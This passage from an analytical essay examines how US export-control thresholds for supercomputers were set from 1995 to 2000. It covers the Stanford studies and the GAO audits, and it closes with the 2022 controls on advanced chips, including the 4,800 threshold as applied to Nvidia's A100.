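This is the weakest part of the method, because the military always has some program that needs more than ordinary computers can offer, so an official could justify a threshold in any year. But the first premise also requires the problems to be of great national importance. Keeping the controls after 1997 would have required showing that the uses still beyond ordinary computers were important enough, and the researchers were already unsure of this for the uses they had identified in 1995. They recommended that the government keep a list of the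 uses that justified the controls, and remove each one when ordinary computers could handle it at a similar cost.

The third premise can fail independently of the others, if governments can no longer control even the fastest computers. This had not happened by 1995. About 250 of the 500 most powerful computers on a public list of installations were rated above the lower bound. But manufacturers were starting to build the largest machines from the same processors used in workstations, and the researchers warned that buyers might one day assemble such machines from parts that no government could track.

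### The evidence for the bounds

The interviews about minimum requirements covered only a small fraction of the roughly 700 programmes, and the study's researchers thought the answers were subjective. Most of the other figures came from databases compiled by the Pentagon office that bought computers for military researchers. To plan its purchases, the office had asked its users what computers they had and what they expected to want.

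Nevertheless, their main chart is described as showing the minimum requirements of about 600 research and testing programmes. Most of those figures cannot be minimums in the sense the method requires. This matters little at the lower end of the chart, because a programme that runs on a 900-Mtops computer needs at most 900 Mtops, which is far below the lower bound. The finding that most military research was already beyond the reach of export controls is therefore fairly safe.

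The upper bound is much less firm than the lower one, because it depends on where a few demanding uses begin. Goodman and colleagues wrote that, of the roughly one-third of applications above the lower bound, about 5% needed 7,000 to 8,000 Mtops. That is about ten of the 600 programmes if they meant 5% of that third, or about thirty if they meant 5% of the total. Even fewer needed 10,000 Mtops or more.

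When a user named a computer that was just adequate, the researchers looked up its Mtops rating, so each answer was the rating of a product the user knew. Several large machines of the day had ratings close to 10,000: an eight-processor Cray C90 at 10,625, a Thinking Machines CM-5 at 10,457 and a Cray T3D at 10,056. The weather forecasters used the C90, and engineers were adapting the blast simulations to run on the CM-5 and T3D. The needs may cluster at 10,000 Mtops partly because these machines had ratings near that figure.

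Other users gave the speed their program had to sustain, in Mflops, and the researchers estimated the Mtops rating a computer would need to deliver it. For the shipboard missile detector they doubled the sustained speed, but for one of the drones they multiplied it by 1.6. A program that must sustain 5,000 Mflops would need a computer rated at 10,000 Mtops by the first conversion and 8,000 by the second, and that difference is enough to move the program from one group to the other. The researchers warned that such figures were "rather general".

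These errors are about as large as the range the estimates were supposed to define. In 1996 the first group began at 7,000 Mtops, only 46% above the lower bound of 4,800. Users always want faster computers, so they may quite possibly have overstated their minimum requirements by half. If they did, the first group really began at about 4,700, below that year's lower bound, and the next group would have set the upper bound. The evidence does show that some important work in 1995 needed controllable machines, since a few programs needed several times the lower bound. But it is too weak to show that the work began at 7,000 Mtops rather than at 5,000 or 9,000.

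Goodman and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that hard data on how military uses related to computing methods and machines were inadequate and often nonexistent. They also wrote that their figures reflected what American users did in practice, and that finding the true minimum would require studying the mathematics of each problem and running trials on different machines. With three months and a deadline set by the talks with Japan, they could have done that for at most a handful of uses.

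### Four possible thresholds

The researchers described four ranges instead of recommending a single number. They advised choosing a level near the lower or upper bound, depending on how cautious the government wanted to be about the military uses.

| Threshold (Mtops) | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 to 5,000 | Covers every machine that officials can control | Soon out of date, in 1996 or 1997 |
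| 5,000 to 7,000 | Gives up very few further military uses; 7,000 should last through 1996 | Little immediate gain for exporters, who had sold only tens of machines this fast |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | Little, until the lower bound forces officials to go this high | Frees the missile detector, acoustic sensors and radar imaging |
| 10,000 to 15,000 | Nothing in the near term | Also frees military weather forecasting, drones and blast simulation |

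The table supports a threshold of about 7,000. It would last longer than a threshold of 5,000, and the researchers saw hardly any important uses between the two levels. Exporters would gain more within one to three years, when the researchers expected machines of this speed to sell for less than a million dollars.

### From the study to the 1996 rule

The study is dated November 1995, but officials were arguing over its findings by July. *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers*, an article in Risk Report, the newsletter of Gary Milhollin's Wisconsin Project, describes the dispute. The Pentagon, supported by the Commerce Department, used the study to press for a threshold of 7,000 to 10,000 Mtops. The Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed this and wanted to keep the existing licence requirement, which began at 500 Mtops, for countries suspected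 of building weapons of mass destruction.

The Pentagon's range is the third in the table, and the researchers had found little compelling reason for it. Perhaps the Pentagon meant to apply 7,000 to some countries and 10,000 to others, as the government eventually did. Shortly before the decision, the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Ease Export Rules on Computers* reported that the new ceiling might be from 7,000 to 10,000. The White House press secretary said he believed the speed was still under consideration.

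President Clinton announced the decision on 6 October. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995), he reasoned that controls should concentrate on exports that had significant military uses and were not so widely available that controls would be ineffective. This resembles the first and third premises. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *Export Controls on Computers*, explains two of the numbers. Officials had "conservatively judged" that computers of up to 7,000 Mtops would be widely available within two years, and had found a significant number of important military uses at 10,000 Mtops and above. The Bureau of Export Administration repeated both reasons in the January 1996 rule and wanted a policy that would remain effective for 18 to 24 months.

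The government based the licence level of 7,000 for civilian buyers in Tier 3 on a forecast of availability, since the figure was close to the lower bound the study expected for 1997. The first group of military uses in the study also began at 7,000, but the government did not rely on this.

Officials did explain the 10,000 figure by military need. This estimate of what weapons work required mainly affected Tier 2, the countries that worried the government less than those in Tier 3, by setting the level above which exports needed a licence. In Tier 3, 10,000 was only the level above which the government might add safeguards to a licence it had already decided to grant.

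By the study's forecasts, 7,000 was a defensible threshold for about a year. In January 1996 it was well above the lower bound, and few important uses fell below it. In 1997 the lower bound would rise above 7,000, and the rule would begin to restrict computers that any determined buyer could get. The annual review that the researchers had asked for could have caught this.

### The 2,000 figure

The fact sheet and the rule's preamble give no reason for the lower 2,000 Mtops level for military buyers in Tier 3. When GAO asked how the government had arrived at that level, officials could not explain it or produce any documents.

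The study does not support it either. A threshold of 2,000 was already less than half the lower bound when it took effect, and Goodman and colleagues had warned against setting any threshold in the range of machines that nobody could control. No technical feature separated a computer just above such a threshold from one just below it, and the owner of the slower one could often exceed the threshold by adding a processor.

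A federal committee on export promotion had already proposed 2,000 Mtops in September 1993, before the negotiation with Japan settled on 1,500, and officials may simply have reused that number. It may also have come from talks with other exporting countries about a successor to CoCom. An official told the Risk Report that the level the Pentagon wanted was several times higher than one the members had already agreed on. The Pentagon wanted 7,000, so the agreed level could well have been about 2,000. By 1998 Germany and Japan both controlled exports above 2,000 Mtops to certain destinations, though they may have been following the American rule.

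### The Pentagon memo

Some Pentagon staff thought their department was asking for too high a level. "We are giving away our technological superiority," one staff member said. The Risk Report obtained an internal memo that drew on research for the study. According to the memo, Pentagon designers were using or would need machines of between 1,000 and 10,000 Mtops to develop missile-defence radars, infrared trackers, acoustic detectors, airborne lasers, stealth aircraft and rocket motors. Many of those machines would no longer need individual export licences.

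The memo comes closer than any other document to connecting the military threshold with military needs, since a level of 2,000 would cover most of its range. But the phrase "using or will need to use" combines the computers designers had with the ones they needed, and the study shows that these can differ widely. The memo also isn't independent evidence. Several of its examples appear in the study with similar figures, so both probably rely on the same data.

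The staff and the researchers disagreed mainly about whether the United States could still control access to these computers. The staff member spoke as though the country still had the advantage and could choose to keep it. Goodman and colleagues thought it had already lost that choice for any machine below 4,000 or 5,000 Mtops, no matter how good the weapons Americans were designing on it. By their figures, the Pentagon's proposal would give up an advantage only on machines between the lower bound and the new threshold, and they had found few important uses between 5,000 and 7,000 Mtops.

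### The case for a lower military threshold

There is still a good argument for a military threshold below the lower bound. The lower bound is what a determined buyer can get despite the rules, but that doesn't mean an American company should openly sell the same machine to a foreign weapons laboratory, install it and maintain it. A laboratory that identifies itself is also the easiest buyer to control, because the seller knows who will have the computer. Refusing the sale forces the laboratory to use a front company or a second-hand dealer and to do without the manufacturer's help.

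Goodman and colleagues partly accepted this, writing that export controls also succeed when they make an adversary's computing more expensive, slower to obtain and less certain. But they doubted that the effect was large for the multiprocessor workstations that set the lower bound, because their makers had designed them to run for years with little or no support.

A low threshold can also alert the government to sales. The researchers suggested that a level of 4,200 to 5,000 might be useful as a "regulatory trigger", which would prompt officials to look more closely at a sale without necessarily blocking it. One of the president's stated goals was to track how foreign buyers used fast computers, and a military laboratory's purchases are the most informative to track.

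The burden on exporters was modest. GAO counted 3,967 computers of at least 2,000 Mtops exported by American companies between January 1996 and September 1997, and only 220 of them went to Tier 3 countries. Twenty of the 220 had individual licences, and 18 of those went to Israel. A licensing office can examine a few hundred sales in two years, even if it cannot track every computer of that speed in the world.

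Computers in this range could benefit some military work, such as designing a strike aircraft. The Energy Department later estimated that they could also benefit India's and Pakistan's nuclear weapons programmes.

The main weakness of the argument is that it depends on reliably telling military buyers from civilian ones. One official told the Risk Report that in countries like China and Russia there was "really no difference" between the two. If that is right, the military threshold stopped only laboratories that admitted they were military or were too well known to hide it. It would still have covered Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories, whose names every licensing officer should have known, but Silicon Graphics still sold to one of them within a year of the rule.

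The argument also supports a low military threshold, but not 2,000 Mtops specifically, since 1,500 or 3,000 would have worked about as well. The argument holds only while computers that fast are rare enough for officials to review each sale. In July 1999, the White House announced that a laptop costing a few thousand dollars would exceed 2,000 Mtops by autumn, according to a transcript posted by the Bureau of Export Administration. The next month, the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) raised the level to 6,500.

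## Whether the military needs were ever defined

Members of Congress were asking about the basis for the 1996 thresholds well before the military level rose to 6,500 Mtops. Unlicensed American computers had reached China and Russia, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million, the legal maximum. Senator Thad Cochran asked GAO to examine the 1996 decision. The main finding of its two reports, published in September, was that nobody in the government had worked out how the countries it worried about would use fast computers for anything other than nuclear weapons.

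### The 1998 audits

GAO identified *Building on the Basics*, by Goodman and colleagues, as the main support for the 1996 thresholds and found large gaps in it. The paper relied on vague limits to claim that nobody could control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, and it judged the cost of stopping leaks to be intolerable without estimating it.

These criticisms are fair, though GAO went too far in writing that the claim had no empirical evidence, since the researchers had collected prices, sales patterns and manufacturers' opinions. GAO also asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer beyond its permitted level, one of the main risks the study identified. The agencies had none, but there had been few checks. American embassy staff had made 20 checks on exported computers in three years, special teams had made 19 more in 1997,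 and China had not allowed any before June 1998.

GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about what "available" meant. GAO applied the legal test of foreign availability, which asks whether a country can freely get comparable goods from outside the United States. It found few foreign suppliers, and American exporters told GAO that they had lost no sales in Tier 3 countries to foreign rivals. Commerce called the test a Cold War concept and preferred to ask whether the machines were available worldwide, whoever had built them. Commerce had the better question, because a weapons laboratory can buy a used Silicon Graphics machine from a dealer, and where it was built makes no difference to the laboratory. But Commerce could not produce figures on the second-hand market either. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that the United States creates some of this availability itself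 by exporting computers and parts.

GAO's other criticism matters more to the question of military need. The government had asked the researchers to assess how well particular countries could use fast computers for military work, and GAO said they had discussed only American uses. GAO overstated its case, because *Building on the Basics* contains a table of foreign capability in selected applications, from which Goodman and colleagues concluded that several countries could use the machines effectively. But they described the table as only a "general indication", and a country's capability in a field does not establish how fast a computer its engineers would need there, or what they would fail to build without it. The assessment the government had commissioned was therefore still missing.

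The researchers went no further because they thought controlling exports to a dozen countries cost the government about as much as controlling exports to half a dozen. The important question was therefore whether the controls should exist at all, and one capable adversary was enough to answer it. This reasoning is sensible if a single threshold applies to every country of concern. But the government used the study to set different thresholds for different groups of countries, and for that it needed to know how the countries differed.

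Officials had sorted countries into tiers by criteria such as their proliferation record, relations with the United States, United Nations sanctions and past licensing decisions. These are reasonable grounds for trusting one buyer more than another, but they can't be used to set a threshold in Mtops.

Before the decision, scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how other countries could use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, but Commerce told GAO that policymakers never received it. The Energy Department's formal study of nuclear uses came too late for the 1996 rule. When GAO asked how specific countries would use fast computers to develop missiles, chemical and biological weapons or conventional arms, officials at Defense and the other agencies had no information.

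GAO's audit was limited because the National Security Council refused to show it the data and analysis that the agencies had used in reaching their final decision. That material may have included better evidence than the Stanford study. But when GAO asked for the basis of the decision, officials from five agencies all pointed to that study, which suggests they had nothing stronger.

### The departments' replies

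Commerce argued that computing mattered less to weapons than GAO assumed. Many military tasks run well enough on computers whose export nobody can control, and a fast computer does not by itself improve a country's arms industry. For these reasons, Commerce said computers were not a "choke point" for military production, and the history of stealth aircraft supports its reasoning. Withholding more computing power achieves very little if an adversary already has enough of it but lacks the other things needed to build weapons.

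GAO answered that no law or regulation makes a choke point the standard for export controls. This is true, but it doesn't show Commerce was wrong about weapons. GAO's stronger reply was that the Defense Department disagreed with Commerce. The law requires Defense to list the technologies it considers critical to American military superiority. In this Militarily Critical Technologies List, Defense described high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern tactical and strategic warfare, and important for developing and using weapons of mass destruction.

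The two departments contradict each other less than GAO suggested. Defense was describing what fast computers do for American forces, which also have test data, materials and experienced engineers. Commerce was thinking of countries that lack some of those things, where the same computer might be of little use. Neither statement helps much in setting a threshold, because neither specifies a speed. Taken literally, Commerce's statement means that access to computers of any speed was not an obstacle to making weapons. There would then be no case for controlling them, yet Commerce was enforcing two thresholds at the time. It presumably meant that access to slower computers was not an obstacle. To show that, it would have had to identify the tasks that need faster ones and the countries able to carry them out.

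Defense replied that it had considered the security risks in 1995. It said it had identified many American military uses at various levels of computing power, and that the Stanford study was only one of many sources. It also said it had already done the threat assessment that GAO was recommending. GAO had reviewed all four sources that officials named and found that the Stanford study was the only one they cited consistently. The department's slides for the House Committee on National Security in October 1995 came almost entirely from that study.

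Defense officials had also told the auditors during the review that nobody had assessed what military advantage particular countries would gain. A former deputy assistant secretary said the department had not done a threat assessment because nobody had asked it to. People at the Pentagon probably did think about the risks in 1995, since some staff objected strongly to the new levels, but they were working from a list of American programmes and the computers American engineers used. Using that list to judge a foreign threat requires assuming that Chinese or Indian engineers would attempt the same things in the same way.

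In December 1997 the House committee ordered Energy and Defense to assess the effects of exporting computers between 2,000 and 7,000 Mtops to Tier 3 countries. Energy finished its nuclear study in six months. Defense had not finished by September 1998, partly because it had waited until July for information from Commerce.

### The follow-up study

Goodman and Wolcott, joined by Patrick Homer, had meanwhile repeated their study in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They asked whether the three premises of the earlier study still held and what range of thresholds would satisfy them. They concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Military uses were plentiful, but it was becoming hard to find any that were extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively, and that would suffer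 severely without a computer the United States could still control.

This result is discouraging because a threshold based on need requires at least one use that meets all three conditions. When the Bureau of Export Administration announced the study in May 1998, it listed the findings on faster chips, cheaper machines and better ways of linking them, but did not mention this one. It also credited the 1995 study with predicting that computers above 2,000 Mtops would be widely available by 1997, although the researchers had already given up on controlling computers below 4,000 Mtops in 1995.

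The new study listed many military uses, each with a performance level. In February 2000, GAO gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a selection from this study and the earlier one. The last column of the table shows when a military buyer in a Tier 3 country could first import without a licence a computer at the lower end of each range.

| Level (Mtops) | Military use | Free of a licence from |
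|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 6,000 | Designing a strike aircraft; detecting submarines by means other than sound | January 2000 |
| 8,000 to 9,000 | Modelling the sea bottom in shallow water; developing infrared trackers for ships | August 2000 |
| 10,457 to 21,125 | Simulating nuclear blasts | August 2000 |
| 15,500 to 17,500 | Modelling turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions | August 2000 |
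| 20,000 to 22,000 | Weather forecasting; blast effects on underground structures; advanced aircraft design | August 2000 |
| 21,125 and above | Submarine design; analysing sound in shallow water | August 2000 |
| 24,000 and above | Developing templates for automatic target recognition | August 2000 |
| 120,000 or more | Processing signals from a towed sonar with several lines | Early 2002 |

As in the 1995 study, some of these figures are just the ratings of the computers the scientists had, such as 10,457 for the Thinking Machines CM-5 and 21,125 for a large Cray C90. GAO's table lists weather forecasting at about twice the 1995 level, probably because the forecasters had since moved to bigger machines.

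GAO reported in a footnote that Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had warned that Mtops were only a rough guide to what a use requires. A problem that ran on a machine with a certain rating might not run on every machine with a higher rating, and might run on some with lower ratings. Some version of a use might also be possible at a level where the list showed none.

This warning makes the list much less useful for setting a threshold. Submarine designers ran their programs at 21,125 Mtops, but an official cannot conclude from this that a threshold of 20,000 would stop submarine design, or that a threshold of 28,000 would make it possible. The list shows that American designers found such machines worth paying for. For most uses, nobody had tried to find out how far below these levels the minimum lay.

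The researchers also tried to learn which countries could productively use fast computers, and for which purposes. They called this a critical question and said they could not answer it. They had asked the American national security agencies and received few replies. The government did not appear to them to be collecting such intelligence systematically, or to know enough about the particular foreign organisations the controls were meant to stop.

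The controls themselves caused some of this ignorance. The 1996 rule raised the thresholds, and the number of licences Commerce approved for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. With fewer applications, the government had less information about who was buying the computers and why. Exporters were supposed to report the buyers instead, but GAO found that some companies had named their dealers as the final users, and one had given the purpose of several computers as "resale". Inspectors could confirm that a computer was there but not how it was being used, and Commerce officials said they no longer reviewed the logs that might have shown this.

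### The August 2000 threshold

Congress had tried to make the president explain the thresholds. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 required him to submit a report whenever he changed the level above which exporters had to notify the government of a computer sale to a Tier 3 country. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, "all potential uses of military significance" at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. Complying would have required roughly the assessment that was missing in 1995.

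President Clinton sent three such reports between July 1999 and August 2000. With the August 2000 report, he announced that the licence level for Tier 3 would rise to 28,000 Mtops for all buyers. GAO compared that report with the 1998 study, which listed 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 Mtops. The president's report mentioned 22 of them, or about one in eight. The count is approximate because the wording made it hard to tell whether some of the uses were the same.

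The omissions were worst in the range where the threshold had moved. Of the 172 uses, 47 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 Mtops, the range that the change opened to civilian buyers. But 17 of the 22 uses in the report lay at or below 21,000 Mtops, and for the other five the report gave only a range from 1,000 to 115,000. A member of Congress would have learned almost nothing from it about what a foreign engineer could do at 25,000 Mtops but not at 20,000. The change was larger for military buyers, whose separate level had been 12,500 Mtops under the February announcement.

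The information was readily available. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which drafted the passages on military uses, took them from the 1998 study but chose to include only three of its ten categories. Its officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to do their own review. That explains why they relied on an existing study, but not why they omitted seven of its categories.

The president's report made general statements about national security: that military projects need more than hardware, that it was important for the United States to stay ahead in computer technology, and that there was little danger of most Tier 2 and Tier 3 countries diverting fast computers from other work and putting them to effective military use. Defense officials cited the 1998 study as the basis for the last statement, although that study had reported lacking the information to judge. The statement may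 well be true, since most of the fifty-odd Tier 3 countries were not designing submarines, but the controls existed because of the few that were. The report acknowledged that Russia and China had the expertise to use fast computers for submarines, advanced aircraft and composite materials. It did not mention India, where GAO had identified organisations that used such computers for military purposes.

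Defense Department officials defended the report, saying that the range of military work that benefits from fast computers was "almost ubiquitous", that much of it could be done on almost any computer, and that a few examples were enough to illustrate this. If they were right, a complete list would not have helped anyone choose a threshold. With 172 uses scattered between the bottom of the scale and 28,000 Mtops, and more above, any threshold would fall just below some uses and just above others. This is a serious argument against deriving the threshold from military need at all, but the law still required the list.

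The White House had accepted the premise a year earlier, in a fact sheet of 1 July 1999. The fact sheet appears in BIS's *Guidance for ECCN 3A981 with respect to controls on fingerprint analysis equipment* (BIS is the later name of the Bureau of Export Administration). According to the fact sheet, the national security agencies had determined that there was "no definitive line" separating levels of computing power by military usefulness. The administration was raising the thresholds because of commercial availability, and wanted Congress to accept an approach tied to what was on the market instead of "ad hoc judgments" about the right level.

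Officials based the 28,000 Mtops threshold on the computers that companies expected to sell soon. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 Mtops. Computer companies told officials that a 6,100 Mtops processor would go on sale that autumn, and that a computer with four of them would reach about 24,000. They also expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. Officials judged that no government could control machines like these, since the companies expected to make tens of thousands of chips and systems a month, so they set the threshold slightly above 26,000.

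The same reasoning had produced the levels announced in July 1999, which GAO traced to the expected speed of computers with four and eight Intel Pentium processors. In the report accompanying those levels, the president conceded that the computers newly freed from control had militarily significant uses, such as designing advanced aircraft and developing sensors to hunt submarines. He added that the government would have needed to control these computers if they had not been so widely available.

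So the computer industry's product schedule drove the threshold. Between July 1999 and August 2000, the level for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose from 7,000 to 12,300, 20,000 and then 28,000 Mtops. No one claimed that military need had quadrupled in those fourteen months. Military uses did not hold the level down either. Researchers in 1995 had singled out research uses at 20,000 Mtops and above as so important that the United States should strictly control their spread, but the threshold passed 20,000 within five years without any public finding that those uses had become less important.

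In the officials' defence, the 1995 study's method allowed a threshold just above the speed of the fastest computer whose export could not be controlled, so the president's report did not need to list 172 uses to justify the 28,000 Mtops threshold. It still had to identify at least one important use that required more than 28,000 Mtops and that some Tier 3 country could pursue, and no such use appears in GAO's account of the report.

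GAO noted that the terms used to judge availability, "widely available" and "uncontrollable," were not defined in law or regulation. Officials said they had relied on the definitions in the two Stanford studies, but GAO found those definitions too general to test. GAO agreed that faster computers were becoming easier to get, but it could not tell whether the thresholds had to rise as far as they did.

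### Linked machines

If availability was to set the threshold, there was a case for a much higher one. In May 1999 Commerce's technical advisory committee on computers reported that people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 Mtops from ordinary machines. Computer companies had seats on the committee and an interest in looser controls, so its report alone might not have been persuasive. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which did not sell computers, confirmed the figure in February 2000, in an analysis of the effects of freeing exports of computers rated between 2,000 and 40,000 Mtops to Tier 3 countries.

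According to GAO, the Livermore analysis argued that it was inconsistent to control single computers at performance levels that a buyer could exceed by linking uncontrolled ones, and said that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Clusters had become much easier to build in three years. Linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost, the necessary software was free or widely sold, and universities around the world taught the programming. An Indian computing centre already on the American list of buyers suspected of weapons work was advertising its own clusters of workstations.

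The president's reports for 2000 discussed clusters but left out the figure of 70,000. GAO wrote that including it would have shown that the control system was ineffective.

This conclusion needs qualification. According to Livermore, a cluster performed at best about a third as well as the best stand-alone parallel computers. If that refers to the work done for a given rating, a cluster rated at 70,000 Mtops did the work of a single machine rated at about 23,000, slightly below the threshold of 28,000. On that reading, the officials' figure was not far wrong. But Livermore also wrote of clusters that could *effectively* provide 50,000 to 70,000 Mtops, which suggests it had already allowed for the lost performance. GAO itself warned against rating a cluster by adding up the ratings of its machines, because the sum ignores the time the machines spend exchanging results.

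Running a cluster was also harder than building one. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that without a manufacturer's software, the owner had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move their data by hand. American laboratories paid vendors to handle this. Livermore's analysts thought it would be less of a problem for India and China, since both had many skilled workers at low wages.

Some military work did not suit clusters. Members of the advisory committee and a Defense official mentioned problems that programmers cannot divide into parallel parts, and battlefield systems that need an immediate answer. GAO pointed out that a threshold could still be effective for such work if the work was militarily important. The president's August report acknowledged that a small number of uses still needed traditional computers, and that a lack of hardware might keep a country from solving certain problems.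 This was the closest thing in the report to a military requirement that export controls could affect, but the report did not identify the uses.

A threshold in Mtops was also a poor way to protect them. Government, industry and academic specialists who met in December 1997 had found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. The August 2000 increase from 20,000 to 28,000 was only a factor of 1.4, so a machine rated above the new threshold might perform worse than one rated below the old threshold. The Defense Department was considering measuring instead the rate at which data move between a computer's processors and its main memory. This would have identified the traditional supercomputers made by Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, which clusters could not easily replace. Industry experts estimated the whole market for them at about 300 machines a year, few enough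 for a licensing office to track. Such a rule would have matched military needs much more closely than 28,000 Mtops did, provided that someone first established which military problems required those machines.

### The assessment that nobody made

In 1998 GAO recommended that the Secretary of Defense find out how, and at what performance levels, countries of concern used fast computers for military purposes, how far those uses threatened the United States, and whether the computers could be controlled. Defense had not done this when GAO returned to the subject in December 2000, and the thresholds had gone up three times in the meantime.

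The assessment would have been difficult. Foreign weapons laboratories do not publish their computing budgets, and the best available evidence might have been little more than informed guesses about a few known programmes. But the Energy Department had done a similar assessment for nuclear weapons in six months, and it distinguished between countries in ways that mattered for policy. A comparable study of Chinese submarine design or Indian missiles would at least have shown whether a lack of computing power was holding either of them back.

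GAO also recommended that a panel of experts examine alternatives to the existing controls, and that Defense study the countermeasures American forces might need if other countries' weapons improved. The Energy Department supported the panel. Commerce and Defense accepted most of GAO's findings about clusters and Mtops but opposed both recommendations. They said the agencies were already studying the alternatives together, but provided no documents describing the joint study when GAO asked for them. Defense also said it continually assessed foreign military capabilities. Commerce thought the best countermeasure was to make sure American forces kept getting the newest computers, a plausible strategy that could work even if export controls failed.

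The auditors had also collected twelve ideas for replacing or supplementing the Mtops thresholds. One, from Sandia National Laboratory, was to allow a computer to be exported once enough of its kind had been sold commercially. A government official told GAO that this idea was flawed because it would not be based on national security interests. The objection applied equally to the threshold in force, which officials had set by forecasting sales.

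Congress had meanwhile ordered an annual report on transfers of sensitive technology, including the Secretary of Defense's assessment of the combined effect of all licensed exports. GAO thought this might answer part of the question. But the assessment did not have to cover computers sold without a licence, which after August 2000 meant any computer up to 28,000 Mtops.

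## Chip controls since 2022 and the case from weapons simulation

For two decades after 2000, the United States kept raising its export thresholds for computers as those on the market became faster. That changed on 7 October 2022 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The Commerce Department began to require licences for sending advanced chips to China, or parts for Chinese supercomputers, and said it would normally refuse them. The rule opens with a long account of how the Chinese military uses fast computers, so it is a natural place to look for an estimate of how much computing those uses need.

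### The uses that officials named

Officials wrote that China was using advanced computers "to improve calculations in weapons design and testing". They named nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and other advanced missiles. They also described uses that depend more on AI, including military planning and logistics, and autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. They did not list codebreaking, a main reason for the older controls, unless they meant to include it under signals intelligence.

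No computing requirement is stated for any of these uses. The closest thing to one is a reference to the "computational loads necessary to model nuclear explosions", which gives no figure.

That phrase comes from the argument for another part of the rule, which required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 tells the government to control what Americans do, as well as what they ship, when their work relates to nuclear weapons, missiles and a few other things. An argument about nuclear weapons could therefore help justify the licence requirement legally, while an argument about AI alone might not have. This may be one reason nuclear weapons are so prominent in the rule.

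The officials who presented the rule talked at least as much about AI. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler said China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was using its computers to watch its citizens and modernise its military.

### The 100-petaflop supercomputer

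The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a million billion floating-point operations per second. About 400 racks, each four feet square and six and a half feet high, would fill that volume. The bureau did not explain the volume limit, which was probably meant to distinguish a single, closely connected machine from servers scattered over a large site.

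China had passed the 100-petaflop threshold six years earlier. Sunway TaihuLight, which the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi began running in 2016, has a theoretical peak of about 125 petaflops and uses Chinese processors. So the threshold could, at most, keep American technology out of later Chinese machines. The bureau noted that China was already moving towards exascale computers, which are at least ten times as fast as the threshold.

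The threshold is also hard to derive from weapons work. The bureau believed China used two computers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, for "nuclear explosive activities". Their theoretical peaks were about 5 and 55 petaflops when the United States blacklisted their operators in 2015. If the bureau was right, China was already running nuclear weapons calculations on a machine with a twentieth of the threshold speed. The Cox Committee's figure for three-dimensional warhead models, a million Mtops, is roughly a thousandth of a petaflop, or a hundred-thousandth of the new threshold.

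In the government's defence, the known weapons sites were already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist, and needed a licence for any American product, whatever its speed, so the threshold did not have to cover them. The 100-petaflop definition mattered for supercomputers that nobody had yet tied to the military.

The rule required a licence for almost any processor, not just advanced chips, if the seller knew it would go into a Chinese supercomputer. One of the listed categories includes microprocessors with a clock speed above 25 megahertz, which desktop computers passed around 1990. But the requirement depends on what the seller knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's successor rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), summarises a comment from a company or trade group that the owner of a smaller computer could quietly add parts from other suppliers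 until the machine passed the threshold. Goodman and colleagues had made the same point in 1995 about workstations with room for extra processors.

The bureau expected the supercomputer provisions to produce five licence applications a year, against 1,600 for the new controls on chips.

### Why precision matters

The supercomputer definition counts operations on long numbers, while the chip threshold also counts operations on short ones. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven, and a 16-bit number, in the usual format, about three. In that format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the next number the computer can store is 2,050.

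Low precision is a serious problem for mesh calculations because each time step often changes a cell's values only slightly. If the numbers have too few bits, some of those changes are lost, and the rounding errors in the others build up over many thousands of steps. Programmers therefore usually use 64-bit numbers for this work.

AI training tolerates much more error. The computer adjusts billions of numerical weights a little at a time, using small samples of data, so the adjustments are already noisy and some extra rounding does little harm. Short numbers also need less memory and simpler circuits, so a designer can fit many more arithmetic units on a chip. Nvidia's A100, the chip that many AI companies were using in 2022, can do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers. On 64-bit numbers it can do 9.7 trillion, or 19.5 trillion with its special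 units for multiplying matrices.

AI chips are more useful to a weapons designer than their 64-bit speed suggests. A program can do part of a physics calculation with low-precision numbers and correct the result with high-precision ones, and engineers can train an AI model to imitate a slow simulation. Nobody in the government published an estimate of how much more useful these methods make the chips.

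### The 4,800 chip threshold

Under the 2022 rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. If the chip handled several lengths, the highest result counted. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The transfer rate matters for AI because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share their results.

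For the A100, the first calculation is

624 × 8 = 4,992,

and the 16-bit figure gives the same answer, since 312 × 16 is also 4,992. That is 4% above the threshold. The A100's links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit.

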